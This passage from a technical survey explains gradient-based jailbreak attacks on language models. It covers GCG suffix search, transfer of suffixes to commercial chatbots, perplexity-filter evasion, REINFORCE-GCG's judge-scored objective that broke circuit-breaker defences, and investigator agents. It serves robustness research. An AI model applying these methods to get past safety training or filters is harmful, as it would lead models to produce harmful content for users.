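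3. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the most negative values.
4. Make *B* copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on every copy to find its actual loss.
6. Make the copy with the lowest loss the current suffix.
7. Return to step 2, and stop after *T* rounds.

Step 6 doesn't compare the winning suffix with the one it replaces, so the loss can rise between rounds. If all *B* swaps increase the loss, the algorithm accepts the one that increases it least.

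Zou and colleagues used 20 positions, with *k* = 256, *B* = 512 and *T* = 500. The shortlists contain 5,120 possible swaps. The program tests about a tenth of them in each round, or 256,000 swaps over a full run. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that a run on two models takes 513,000 model evaluations. That is 513 per round for each model, which matches 512 tests and one gradient computation. They also estimate that such attacks need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

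The difference between GCG and AutoPrompt looks minor. In each round, AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and runs all its tests there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over every position.

### A toy example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words (*lamp*, *oak*, *river* and *stone*) and the suffix has two positions. The current suffix, "lamp stone", has a loss of 4.0. With *k* = 2, the program shortlists two swaps at each position, and here it tests all four. The numbers are invented.

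| New suffix | Estimated change | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| oak stone | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| river stone | −0.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| stone stone | +0.4 | 4.4 | not tested |
| lamp river | −0.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| lamp lamp | −0.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| lamp oak | +0.1 | 4.1 | not tested |

The gradient estimate ranks "oak stone" highest, but that swap makes the loss worse. This can happen when the embeddings of *oak* and *lamp* are far apart. "Lamp river" does best in the exact test, and it raises the probability of the target text from about 1.8% to 6.1%. AutoPrompt would have missed this swap if it had happened to choose the first position, where the best available loss is 3.7. The next round needs a new gradient because the old estimates apply only around "lamp stone".

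The untested swaps might have been better still, but the method works as long as some good swaps reach the shortlist.

### One suffix for many requests and models

A suffix found for one request may not work on another. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues gave each training request its own affirmative target and minimised the total loss:

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{m}\sum_{j}-\log p_m\big(y_j^{*}\mid x_j\oplus s\big)$$

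Here *j* runs over the requests and *m* over the models. The program clips the gradients to the same length, so that no request dominates, and sums them to make the shortlists. It then chooses the candidate with the lowest total loss. The program starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than optimising for every request from the start.

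Adding gradients across models works only if the models share a tokenizer, because each entry in the gradient has to refer to the same token in every model. The Vicuna models, open chatbots trained on ChatGPT's responses, meet this condition. But the finished suffix is ordinary text, so an attacker can paste it into a prompt for a model with a different vocabulary.

Some of the suffixes were partly readable, though others had no obvious meaning. One contained a fragment asking the model to restate the first sentence and begin with "Sure", which is roughly what the loss rewards. Zou and colleagues had the impression that using more requests and models made such fragments more common.

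### AdvBench and the white-box results

Existing benchmarks tested whether an attack could fool a classifier, so Zou et al. built AdvBench. It has 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and 500 harmful requests, called behaviours. An attack succeeds on a string if the model outputs it exactly, and on a behaviour if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out.

A language model wrote most of AdvBench. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours themselves, then repeatedly showed five examples to a version of Vicuna without safety training and asked for ten more. This method resembles Perez and colleagues' few-shot generation, and it also produced repetitive examples. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that 25 of the original requests contain the word "bomb".

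Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and two methods that optimise continuous representations of tokens. PEZ adjusts embeddings and repeatedly projects them onto real tokens, while GBDA optimises a probability distribution over tokens. The first two columns show results for prompts optimised one at a time. The last two show results for a single suffix, which was tested on the 25 behaviours used to optimise it and on 100 others.

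| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single behaviours | 25 training behaviours | 100 held-out behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
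| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG at eliciting harmful behaviours from Vicuna. Vicuna is easy to break, so almost any competent search over real tokens works. GCG's better optimiser matters when the task is hard, either because the model has to produce an exact string or because it has stronger safety training.

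Surprisingly, on Llama 2, one universal suffix shared by 25 behaviours succeeded on 88% of them, while suffixes tailored to single behaviours succeeded only 56% of the time. The search for a universal suffix adds behaviours one at a time, which changes the loss and may keep the search from getting stuck. The difference could also be luck, since each universal result comes from a single suffix. Meade and colleagues later found large differences between runs. When they optimised three suffixes, each on the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models together, two drew no harmful responses from either model.

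### Transfer to commercial models

The finding that suffixes transfer between models attracted the most attention. Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and 13B, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models, whose weights they couldn't see, using 388 new behaviours.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
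|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

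The paper's text gives slightly different figures, including 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. These models all date from 2023, and the team had warned the companies before publishing, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

The ensemble row counts an attack as successful if it works with any of the three short suffixes or with the long one that joins them. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it overstates how reliable any one suffix is. The PaLM 2 figures also come from a lenient test, because the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and needed only one to be harmful. The joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 than the short ones, apparently because GPT-4 often failed to understand so much gibberish and asked what the user meant.

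Zou and colleagues suggest that suffixes built on Vicuna work on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna learned from GPT-3.5's responses and is in effect a distilled copy of it. In computer vision, attacks are known to transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. Claude's resistance is harder to interpret, since its chat interface seemed to run a content filter before the model saw the prompt. Some attacks may have failed because of the filter rather than the model.

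The wording of the request also affected whether the attack worked. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work. This suggests that the suffix makes a refusal less likely in general, and that borderline requests then need only a small change in wording.

### Why longer searches transferred less

In the run on all four open models, transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation as the loss fell steeply. In the second half, the loss flattened out and transfer got worse, which Zou and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Early on, the easiest way to reduce the loss is probably to weaken refusal in general, in a way that may also work on other models. Once that stops helping, further improvements come from quirks of the particular models and requests in the training set.

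*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar effect between requests on the same model, which is universality rather than transfer. Suffixes that finished with a loss of 1.5 or more, which would normally count as failed searches, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time. The most universal suffix had a loss of 2.04 and worked on 93.1% of requests, more than any low-loss suffix. On Mistral-7B, suffixes optimised for only ten steps worked on other requests 30% of the time. *AnchorRep* also attributes the effect to overfitting, in this case to the tokens of the original request.

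An attacker who wants a suffix that transfers to other models therefore shouldn't automatically keep the one with the lowest loss, although Zou and colleagues did this in their main experiments. It would be better to save suffixes during the search and test them on a model the search hasn't used.

### How far do suffixes transfer?

Meade and colleagues tested whether the suffixes transfer to other models, using 13 open models. They repeated the optimisation on three of the original sets of source models, with three suffixes for each set. They changed the scoring by using a classifier instead of string matching, which they considered brittle, and by subtracting the success rate without a suffix, so that a model that already answers harmful requests wouldn't count as broken.

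The suffixes transferred to only some models. They failed most clearly on models that had learned safety from preference data, meaning comparisons between better and worse responses. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain from the suffixes was zero. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Optimising directly on the preference-trained models didn't solve the problem. Suffixes built for Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful responses by only four percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example responses were much easier to jailbreak.

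Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. This seems right, though their results may understate how much transfer is possible, because they used the lowest-loss suffix from each run and overfitting probably made those suffixes transfer less well.

Newer results mostly support them. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimised adversarial tokens on each of five open models and tried them on the other four. No other model's tokens succeeded on more than 1% of requests to Llama 2, but tokens optimised on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna up to 73% of the time. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, similarly found that suffixes from the better-defended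 Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. Suffixes seem to transfer mostly from models that are hard to break to models that are easier to break, which puts an attacker who can only practise on weak open models at a disadvantage.

The gap to commercial models has also widened. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG for prompt injection against AI agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email. The researchers tried attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B on seven other models. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception,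 at 7.7% for attacks optimised over many tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because making an agent perform a specific action is harder than getting a chatbot to answer. Still, the test favoured the attacker by including only attacks that had already worked on one model.

### What makes a suffix carry over

Ball and colleagues, who include one of GCG's original developers, looked for properties that predict success. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. Their analysis uses the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of request:

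$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding *v* to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones. The push of a suffix *s* on a request *x* is how far it moves the activations back along this direction:

$$\text{push}=\langle a_{x},v\rangle-\langle a_{x\oplus s},v\rangle$$

Suffixes with a strong push worked on more requests and more models. Requests that were less aligned with the refusal direction to begin with were easier to break. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one hardly mattered, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in success within a model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. These results fit the idea that a universal suffix suppresses refusal in general, largely regardless of topic.

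These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also used them to modify the attack and raised its success rate, which makes a causal role more likely.

Another explanation is that suffixes work by taking over the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) finds that more universal suffixes take over more of the model's processing of the prompt. This can't fully explain why the attacks work, because when Eddoubi and colleagues put the adversarial tokens before the request, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request even when the attack succeeded.

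### Perplexity filters and fluent suffixes

An obvious objection to GCG is that its suffixes are easy to spot. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\log \text{PPL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is low for ordinary sentences and high for gibberish, so Jain and colleagues built a filter that rejects any prompt with higher perplexity than every plain AdvBench request. They also tried a windowed version, which checks the prompt ten tokens at a time so that a long fluent request doesn't mask a short strange suffix. On five open models, the windowed filter caught every GCG attack and the first filter let through at most 1%.

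An attacker who knows about the filter can add fluency to the objective:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{PPL}}$$

This worked surprisingly badly. With α = 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack was little better than sending the request alone. GCG has only 20 discrete tokens to work with, and few combinations are both fluent and effective, whereas in computer vision an optimiser would be expected to satisfy both terms easily. Shorter suffixes helped somewhat: at the same α, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and about 20% for 20-token suffixes.

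The plain filter also flagged about 6% of a set of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged about 9%. Jain and colleagues concluded that discarding so many legitimate requests would be untenable, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

A filter like this defends well against GCG as published, but that doesn't show that gradient-style search is harmless. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's exact tests but takes its candidates from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. The model proposes tokens that would read naturally, and the program keeps whichever most improves an objective that combines the target-text loss with penalties for high perplexity and for being flagged by a safety classifier. The attack needs the target model's token probabilities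 but not its gradients. Turbal and colleagues report higher success than earlier methods and fewer detections by both kinds of filter. The weakness that Jain and colleagues found therefore seems to come from how GCG proposes tokens, and defenders can't count on it lasting.

### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Papers from 2026 have taken GCG apart piece by piece, and one project, Claudini, has coding agents do the redesigning.

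**Ranking the swaps.** Xu and colleagues object that GCG's ranking conflates whether a swap moves the embedding in the right direction with how far it moves it. A token can outrank a better-aligned one just because it is farther away, as *oak* did in the toy example. Their method first shortlists tokens by the angle between the swap and the downhill direction, then favours larger steps within that shortlist. On AdvBench, the full attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG. The improvement can't all be attributed to the new ranking, because Xu and colleagues also changed the loss, and an earlier variant, I-GCG, also reached 100% while ranking swaps the way GCG does.

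The optimised tokens don't have to come at the end of the prompt. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised them as prefixes, which succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen 2.5 (60% against 45%) but less often on Mistral (71% against 94%). Moving the finished tokens to the other end of the prompt sometimes rescued a failed attack. On Vicuna, prefixes succeeded 83% of the time in their original place and 99% when the researchers counted success in either place. Some of this gain comes simply from making a second attempt, but a safety test that tries only one position will miss some successful attacks. In Hofer and colleagues' agent experiments, splitting the tokens between both sides of the injected instruction worked best, with about 14% success against 8% for a prefix and 3% for a suffix.

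**Breadth of search.** GCG follows a single suffix for 500 steps, so an early choice can commit it to a poor region of the search space. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same 500 steps to run ten searches of 30 steps each, then continue the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 43.7% to 78.7%, and its average on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%. The rate on Gemma-7B rose only from 5.8% to 7.2%, which agrees with what Meade and colleagues found.

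Much of the gain came from how the program chose among suffixes. A suffix can have a low average loss because its loss on easy requests keeps falling after it already works on them. Xiao and colleagues therefore also looked at how many requests a suffix covered and at its loss on the hardest ones. Success on Llama 2 was 55.0% when they used these criteria only to choose which searches to continue and chose the final suffix by average loss.

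Ciosek and colleagues found that GCG can work without the backward pass that computes the gradient. They trained a linear model to predict the gradient from the target model's internal activations and used the prediction to make the shortlists. Success rates were about the same as with the real gradient (50.9% against 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% against 17.2% on Llama 2), and the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. A wrong prediction does little harm because the program still tests every candidate exactly.

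Hofer and colleagues also tried proposing tokens at random, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. On Qwen3-4B, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. Ciosek and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether this holds more widely. Their random baseline used one random suffix per request with no testing, so its poor results show only that search is necessary. Hofer and colleagues' comparison covers one small model and two kinds of agent task, and the gradient may still help with chatbots or exact strings. In their setting, though, GCG worked because of the exact tests, and even those weren't the best use of computing time. An attack in which GPT-5 wrote and refined readable injections succeeded 45% of the time on the same model, compared with 24% for GCG, and needed only black-box access.

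## REINFORCE-GCG (2025): gradient search with a judge's score as its objective

GCG makes an affirmative opening more likely and relies on the model to then comply with the request. In February 2025, Geisler and colleagues reported that models often don't comply even after such an opening. In one of their examples, GCG found a suffix that gave the opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google. This was nearly ideal by GCG's own measure, but the rest of the model's response was harmless.

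REINFORCE-GCG keeps GCG's search over tokens but replaces the fixed target text with a judge's score of whole responses. It is named after REINFORCE, a 1992 policy-gradient algorithm.

### Consistent objectives

An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The idea comes from a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on testing defences against adversarial examples. The target-text loss is not consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suffix gives the affirmative opening a probability of 60% but never leads to a harmful answer, while another gives it 5% and leads to harmful answers 30% of the time. The losses are about 0.5 and 3.0, so GCG keeps the first suffix, which never works. A better optimiser doesn't help, because it still minimises the same loss.

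This matters most to people testing defences. If GCG fails against a model, the model may be robust, or it may just be unlikely to produce that opening. Developers know that attackers aim for "Sure, here is", so they have good reason to start by training the model not to say it. Geisler and colleagues argue that a test with a fixed target could then greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

### Deriving the gradient

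The consistent alternative is *J*(*s*), the average score of the responses that the target model actually gives to a request *x* with the suffix *s*. The judge sees the request and the response but not the suffix, so *s* affects the score only by changing which responses are likely. Sampling text has no derivative, but the policy gradient gets around this, as it does when researchers train an attacker model. Writing the average as a sum over all possible responses, and using the fact that ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*,

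$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla p(y\mid x\oplus s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x\oplus s)\big]$$

REINFORCE-GCG takes the gradient with respect to the one-hot entries of the suffix instead of an attacker model's weights. This requires white-box access to the target model, because the gradient runs through it.

Geisler and colleagues also subtract a baseline from each score to reduce noise. This doesn't bias the result as long as the baseline *b* doesn't depend on the response it is subtracted from, since

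$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log p\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y p(y\mid x\oplus s)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The leave-one-out baseline meets this condition by using the average score of the *other* responses. For *K* independent samples, response *i* gets the weight

$$w_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

and the loss that the program minimises is

$$\ell(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\log p(y_i\mid x\oplus s)$$

Suppose the judge gives four responses scores of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

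| Score | Average of the other three | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | +0.73 |

The weights sum to zero. Minimising the loss makes the last response more likely and the other three less likely. This includes the response that scored 0.2, because its score is slightly below the other responses' average.

The researchers in effect add an imaginary fifth response with a score of 0.1 to every baseline, so that the search has a direction even when all four responses score 0. Four harmless responses get weights of −0.025 each, which pushes the search away from all of them. Four responses that score 1 get +0.225 each. In the example above, the weights become −0.275, −0.275, −0.025 and +0.725, which no longer sum to zero.

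Ordinary GCG is the special case in which the "sampler" always returns the affirmative opening, the score is always 1, and there is no baseline. ℓ is then exactly the target-text loss. Seen this way, GCG estimates the expected score from one sample that the model may never produce.

### Which responses to use

Sampling honestly from the target model would work badly at first, since a safety-trained model refuses nearly every time. REINFORCE-GCG uses up to four responses, most of which aren't random samples at all:

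- The seed is normally the affirmative opening, which the target model extends to 128 tokens. The opening counts as scoring at least 0.5, whatever the judge's verdict, so that it always gives the search some direction.
- The greedy response is what the model produces by taking the most likely token at every step.
- The random response is a sample at a temperature of 0.7.
- The remembered response is a harmful one from earlier in the search. It joins the set once some response scores above 0.2.

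The judge is a 13-billion-parameter model that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a response carries out the harmful request. The score compares the probability of "yes" with that of the most likely other token:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{other}}}$$

The judge's score is nearly always close to 0 or 1, which gives the search little guidance. The researchers therefore also score the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of a response. They weight the first token five times as heavily as the 128th. When two responses begin with the same words, those shared words get the higher of the two scores.

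Each step then runs like a step of GCG with the new loss, except that the program first generates and scores the responses. Once the greedy response is harmful, REINFORCE-GCG adds a safeguard and accepts only swaps that keep the response harmful.

The expected score is a consistent objective, but these adjustments depart from the derivation, so the program optimises a rough approximation to it. The responses aren't independent draws from the model, so the estimate is biased. The baseline also shifts whenever the set of responses changes, so losses from different steps aren't strictly comparable. Geisler and colleagues say that their loss is "not strictly consistent" for these reasons, though they found that it tracked the attack's progress well.

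REINFORCE-GCG is also slower than ordinary GCG. On one H100 graphics processor, a step of ordinary GCG took 1.3 seconds. A step of REINFORCE-GCG took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Testing the 512 swaps against 128-token responses, instead of a short opening, took 8.9 of those 13.2 seconds. Even so, on Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE-GCG beat ordinary GCG at most time budgets, including when GCG ran for 5,000 steps instead of the usual 500.

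### Results on HarmBench

The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful behaviours that comes with its own judge. The researchers also tried the new objective with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that treats each token as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, updates all the mixtures at once using the gradient, and then rounds them to real tokens. The table gives attack success rates for responses of up to 512 tokens.

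| Target model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, judge's score | PGD, fixed target | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

GCG's success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3 8B and rose on every other model tested, without tuning of the underlying attack. Each rate is based on one attempt per request and only the greedy response.

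The search may have found responses that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. REINFORCE-GCG used the same judge for the search and the final test, so its results can't settle this. The PGD results are more informative because a smaller judge guided the search and a larger one did the final scoring. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the search judge rated 96% of the 128-token responses as harmful, while the test judge rated 70% as harmful. With a fixed target, the figures were 66% and 58%, so optimising against a judge widened the gap from 8 to 26 points. On Llama 3, the test judge rated the new objective below the fixed target at 128 tokens (48% against 55%), but above it at 512 tokens. Most of the improvement remains when the judge changes, but some of it probably comes from exploiting the search judge's errors.

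### The circuit-breaker result

The most quoted result concerns the defence in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which trains a model to reroute the internal representations that lead to harmful output, so that generation breaks down. The paper reports that this cut compliance with harmful requests by an average of 90% on Llama 3 across a range of attacks.

With the ordinary affirmative seed, Geisler and colleagues' attack raised success against the defended Llama 3 from 2% to 23%. They summarise the improvement as 2% to 50%, but those two numbers aren't directly comparable. To reach 50%, they used harmful responses from successful attacks on the undefended Llama 3 as seeds, and measured success only on the requests for which they had such a response.

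A fairer comparison uses AdvPrefix, a separate method that generates openings suited to a particular model.

| Objective and seed | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, affirmative opening | 35% | 2% |
| Fixed target, AdvPrefix opening | 70% | 14% |
| Judge's score, affirmative opening | 73% | 23% |
| Judge's score, AdvPrefix opening | 81% | 48% |

With the same AdvPrefix seeds, the new objective raised success against the defence from 14% to 48%. This is strong evidence that the defence was weaker than it had appeared in tests with a fixed target. Without the defence, almost all of the improvement came from choosing a better fixed target rather than from the new objective. AdvPrefix takes about five minutes per request on two H100s.

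Schwinn and Geisler (2024) had already broken the circuit breaker defence on 100% of requests in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* by changing the embeddings directly. Users can't type such an attack into a chatbot, so REINFORCE-GCG's later result is more practical. That result may slightly overstate the harm, because the defended model often began to stutter late in its responses.

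### Where the gain comes from

The researchers tested the set of responses on Llama 3 by adding one piece at a time. The fixed target alone succeeded 35% of the time. Adding a random response and extending the seed to 128 tokens left the success rate at 34% to 36%. Adding the remembered response raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy response raised it to 73%. Random sampling, the standard part of REINFORCE, therefore made little difference by itself and seems to matter mainly as a source of responses worth remembering.

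One run on Llama 3 shows how this can happen. At step 7, a random response was harmful, and the program stored it. By step 17 the greedy response was harmful too, and after that random responses were harmful more often. The seed became more likely at first, then less likely once the greedy response had turned harmful. The seed got the search started, and the search then moved to responses the model was more likely to give.

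GCG uses its loss both to propose swaps and to choose among them. In another experiment that separated these uses, choosing mattered more. Using the new objective only for choosing, with swaps proposed by the ordinary affirmative gradient, gave most of the benefit. Even random proposals beat standard GCG by a wide margin when the new objective was used to choose among them. This fits what Hofer and colleagues later found for prompt injection.

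This makes white-box access less of a limit than it first appears. A version with random proposals wouldn't need gradients, though it would still need the target model's probabilities for whole responses, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. The objective itself needs neither, and *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) starts from the same expected score and uses a diffusion language model to propose prompts for black-box targets. Geisler and colleagues present the need for weights as a safeguard against misuse. This holds for their program, but other methods can pursue the same objective without the weights.

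### Later objectives for the same search

Other researchers have since dropped the fixed target in different ways. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) maximises the probability that the response is unsafe, without specifying any text. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) picks the best response the model has produced so far, optimises the suffix towards that text, then repeats. This resembles keeping only the remembered response from REINFORCE-GCG. In its developers' comparison at equal budgets, the dynamic attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests, against 48.3% for a REINFORCE baseline. The budget may explain part of that gap, since REINFORCE uses so much computation on each step, but the result suggests that averaging over several responses isn't essential.

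*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and uses neither a target nor a judge during the search. The search only makes the first token of the response as unpredictable as possible, and the tester then draws many responses in the hope that one is harmful. The attack looks ineffective if the tester draws only one. With 50 draws on Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 64% of requests after five GCG steps, compared with 46% for the affirmative target. In another comparison, the full attack reached 84% and sampling 50 responses with no attack reached 46%, so drawing more responses accounts for a good part of the success. HarmBench scores only the greedy response, so it misses failures of this kind, as do REINFORCE-GCG's published success rates.

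### Changing what the judge scores

Nobody seems to have published a test of REINFORCE-GCG itself on factuality or unlearning, the two other uses that Geisler and colleagues suggested.

*Claudini* (2026) comes closest to testing REINFORCE-GCG with a different reward. It benchmarks attack algorithms on forcing a model to output ten random tokens. For REINFORCE-GCG, it replaced the judge's score with the share of tokens that matched, and replaced the seed and remembered responses with 16 independent samples. REINFORCE-GCG had an average final loss of about 16, compared with 4.43 for plain GCG. *Claudini* cautions that a poor result on this benchmark doesn't make a method weak. A model almost never produces the target tokens by chance, so nearly every sample would score close to zero and give the search little guidance. The result shows how much the method depends on a good seed.

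Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) define an objective of the same form for factuality in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. They look for rewordings of a question that make a model answer unfaithfully to a document it has been given, and *R* scores unfaithfulness. Their version of GCG returns to a fixed target, "Unable to answer", instead of optimising this score. It succeeded on between 0% and 27% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

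A judge-guided search in which an attacker model rewrote the questions did better than GCG in 12 of 15 comparisons. A search adapted from *SECA* (2025) used the same fixed target as GCG and matched or beat the judge-guided search in all 15, so fluent rewordings apparently mattered more than the objective. The fixed target still affects what counts as a success. The model declined to answer or hedged in 56% of the adapted search's successes and made something up in only 6%. A researcher who cares about invented facts would want a judge that distinguishes them from refusals and hedging.

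Work on unlearning has also used gradient search and judge scores separately. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) runs ordinary GCG with the first eight tokens of the correct answer as its target. *REBEL* (2026) and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) use no gradients. In both, an attacker model refines prompts and a judge scores how much supposedly deleted information the responses leak. *REBEL* found that optimised prompts could often recover knowledge that had appeared to be gone in ordinary tests.

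Combining gradient search with a leakage judge would be straightforward, but the results could mislead even if the judge is accurate. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that an optimised prompt can itself contain information. One earlier evaluation had optimised 100-token strings on fewer than ten questions, and strings that long could easily encode the answers. If they did, a high score would reflect knowledge the search had put into the prompt, and the model might still have forgotten the material. Harmful-request tests have less of this problem, because the tester only needs to know whether the model will comply. For unlearning, a tester would need a control, such as running the same search on a model that never learned the material.

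## Investigator agents (2025–2026): attackers trained to elicit any described behaviour

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker model, called an investigator, to make a target model more likely to produce a chosen text, which can be anything, harmful or not. This is the kind of objective that GCG optimizes with gradient search. REINFORCE-GCG, from the same month, instead used gradient search to optimize a judge's score, the usual reward for a trained attacker.

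### One search for many goals

GCG runs a new search for every request, and that search doesn't help with the next request unless the suffix it finds happens to be universal. Li and colleagues do most of the computing in advance by training a model, the investigator, to read a target text and write prompts likely to produce it. Given a new target, the investigator writes 25 candidates, and the program keeps the one that makes the target text most probable. Researchers call this amortised search because it spreads the compute for one training run over every later target, so it saves compute only if there are enough targets.

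Perez and colleagues' trained attackers were also amortised, but each had a single goal, eliciting offensive replies, built into its weights. The investigator takes its goal as an input, so one model can pursue thousands of goals. It needs the target model's probabilities for texts that the tester supplies, but not the target's gradients.

### An objective with room for several strategies

Let *y* be the target text, *x* a prompt, $p_m$ the target model's probabilities and $p_\theta$ the investigator's. The reward is

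$$\mathcal{R}(p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the target-text loss with its sign reversed, averaged over many targets.

Li and colleagues use the text "over the lazy dog" to show why the reward isn't enough. A prompt can ask the model to repeat those words, or it can supply "The quick brown fox jumps" and let the model finish the sentence. Both strategies make the text very probable, but repetition shows only that the model will copy what a user types, while continuation shows that it produces the text by itself in a natural context. An investigator that maximises the reward alone will settle on whichever strategy scores slightly better.

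The full objective therefore has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta)=\mathcal{R}(p_\theta)+\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid y)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_m(x)\big]$$

The β₁ term is the investigator's entropy, the same bonus for variety that Hong and colleagues used. The β₂ term penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, which keeps out GCG-style gibberish.

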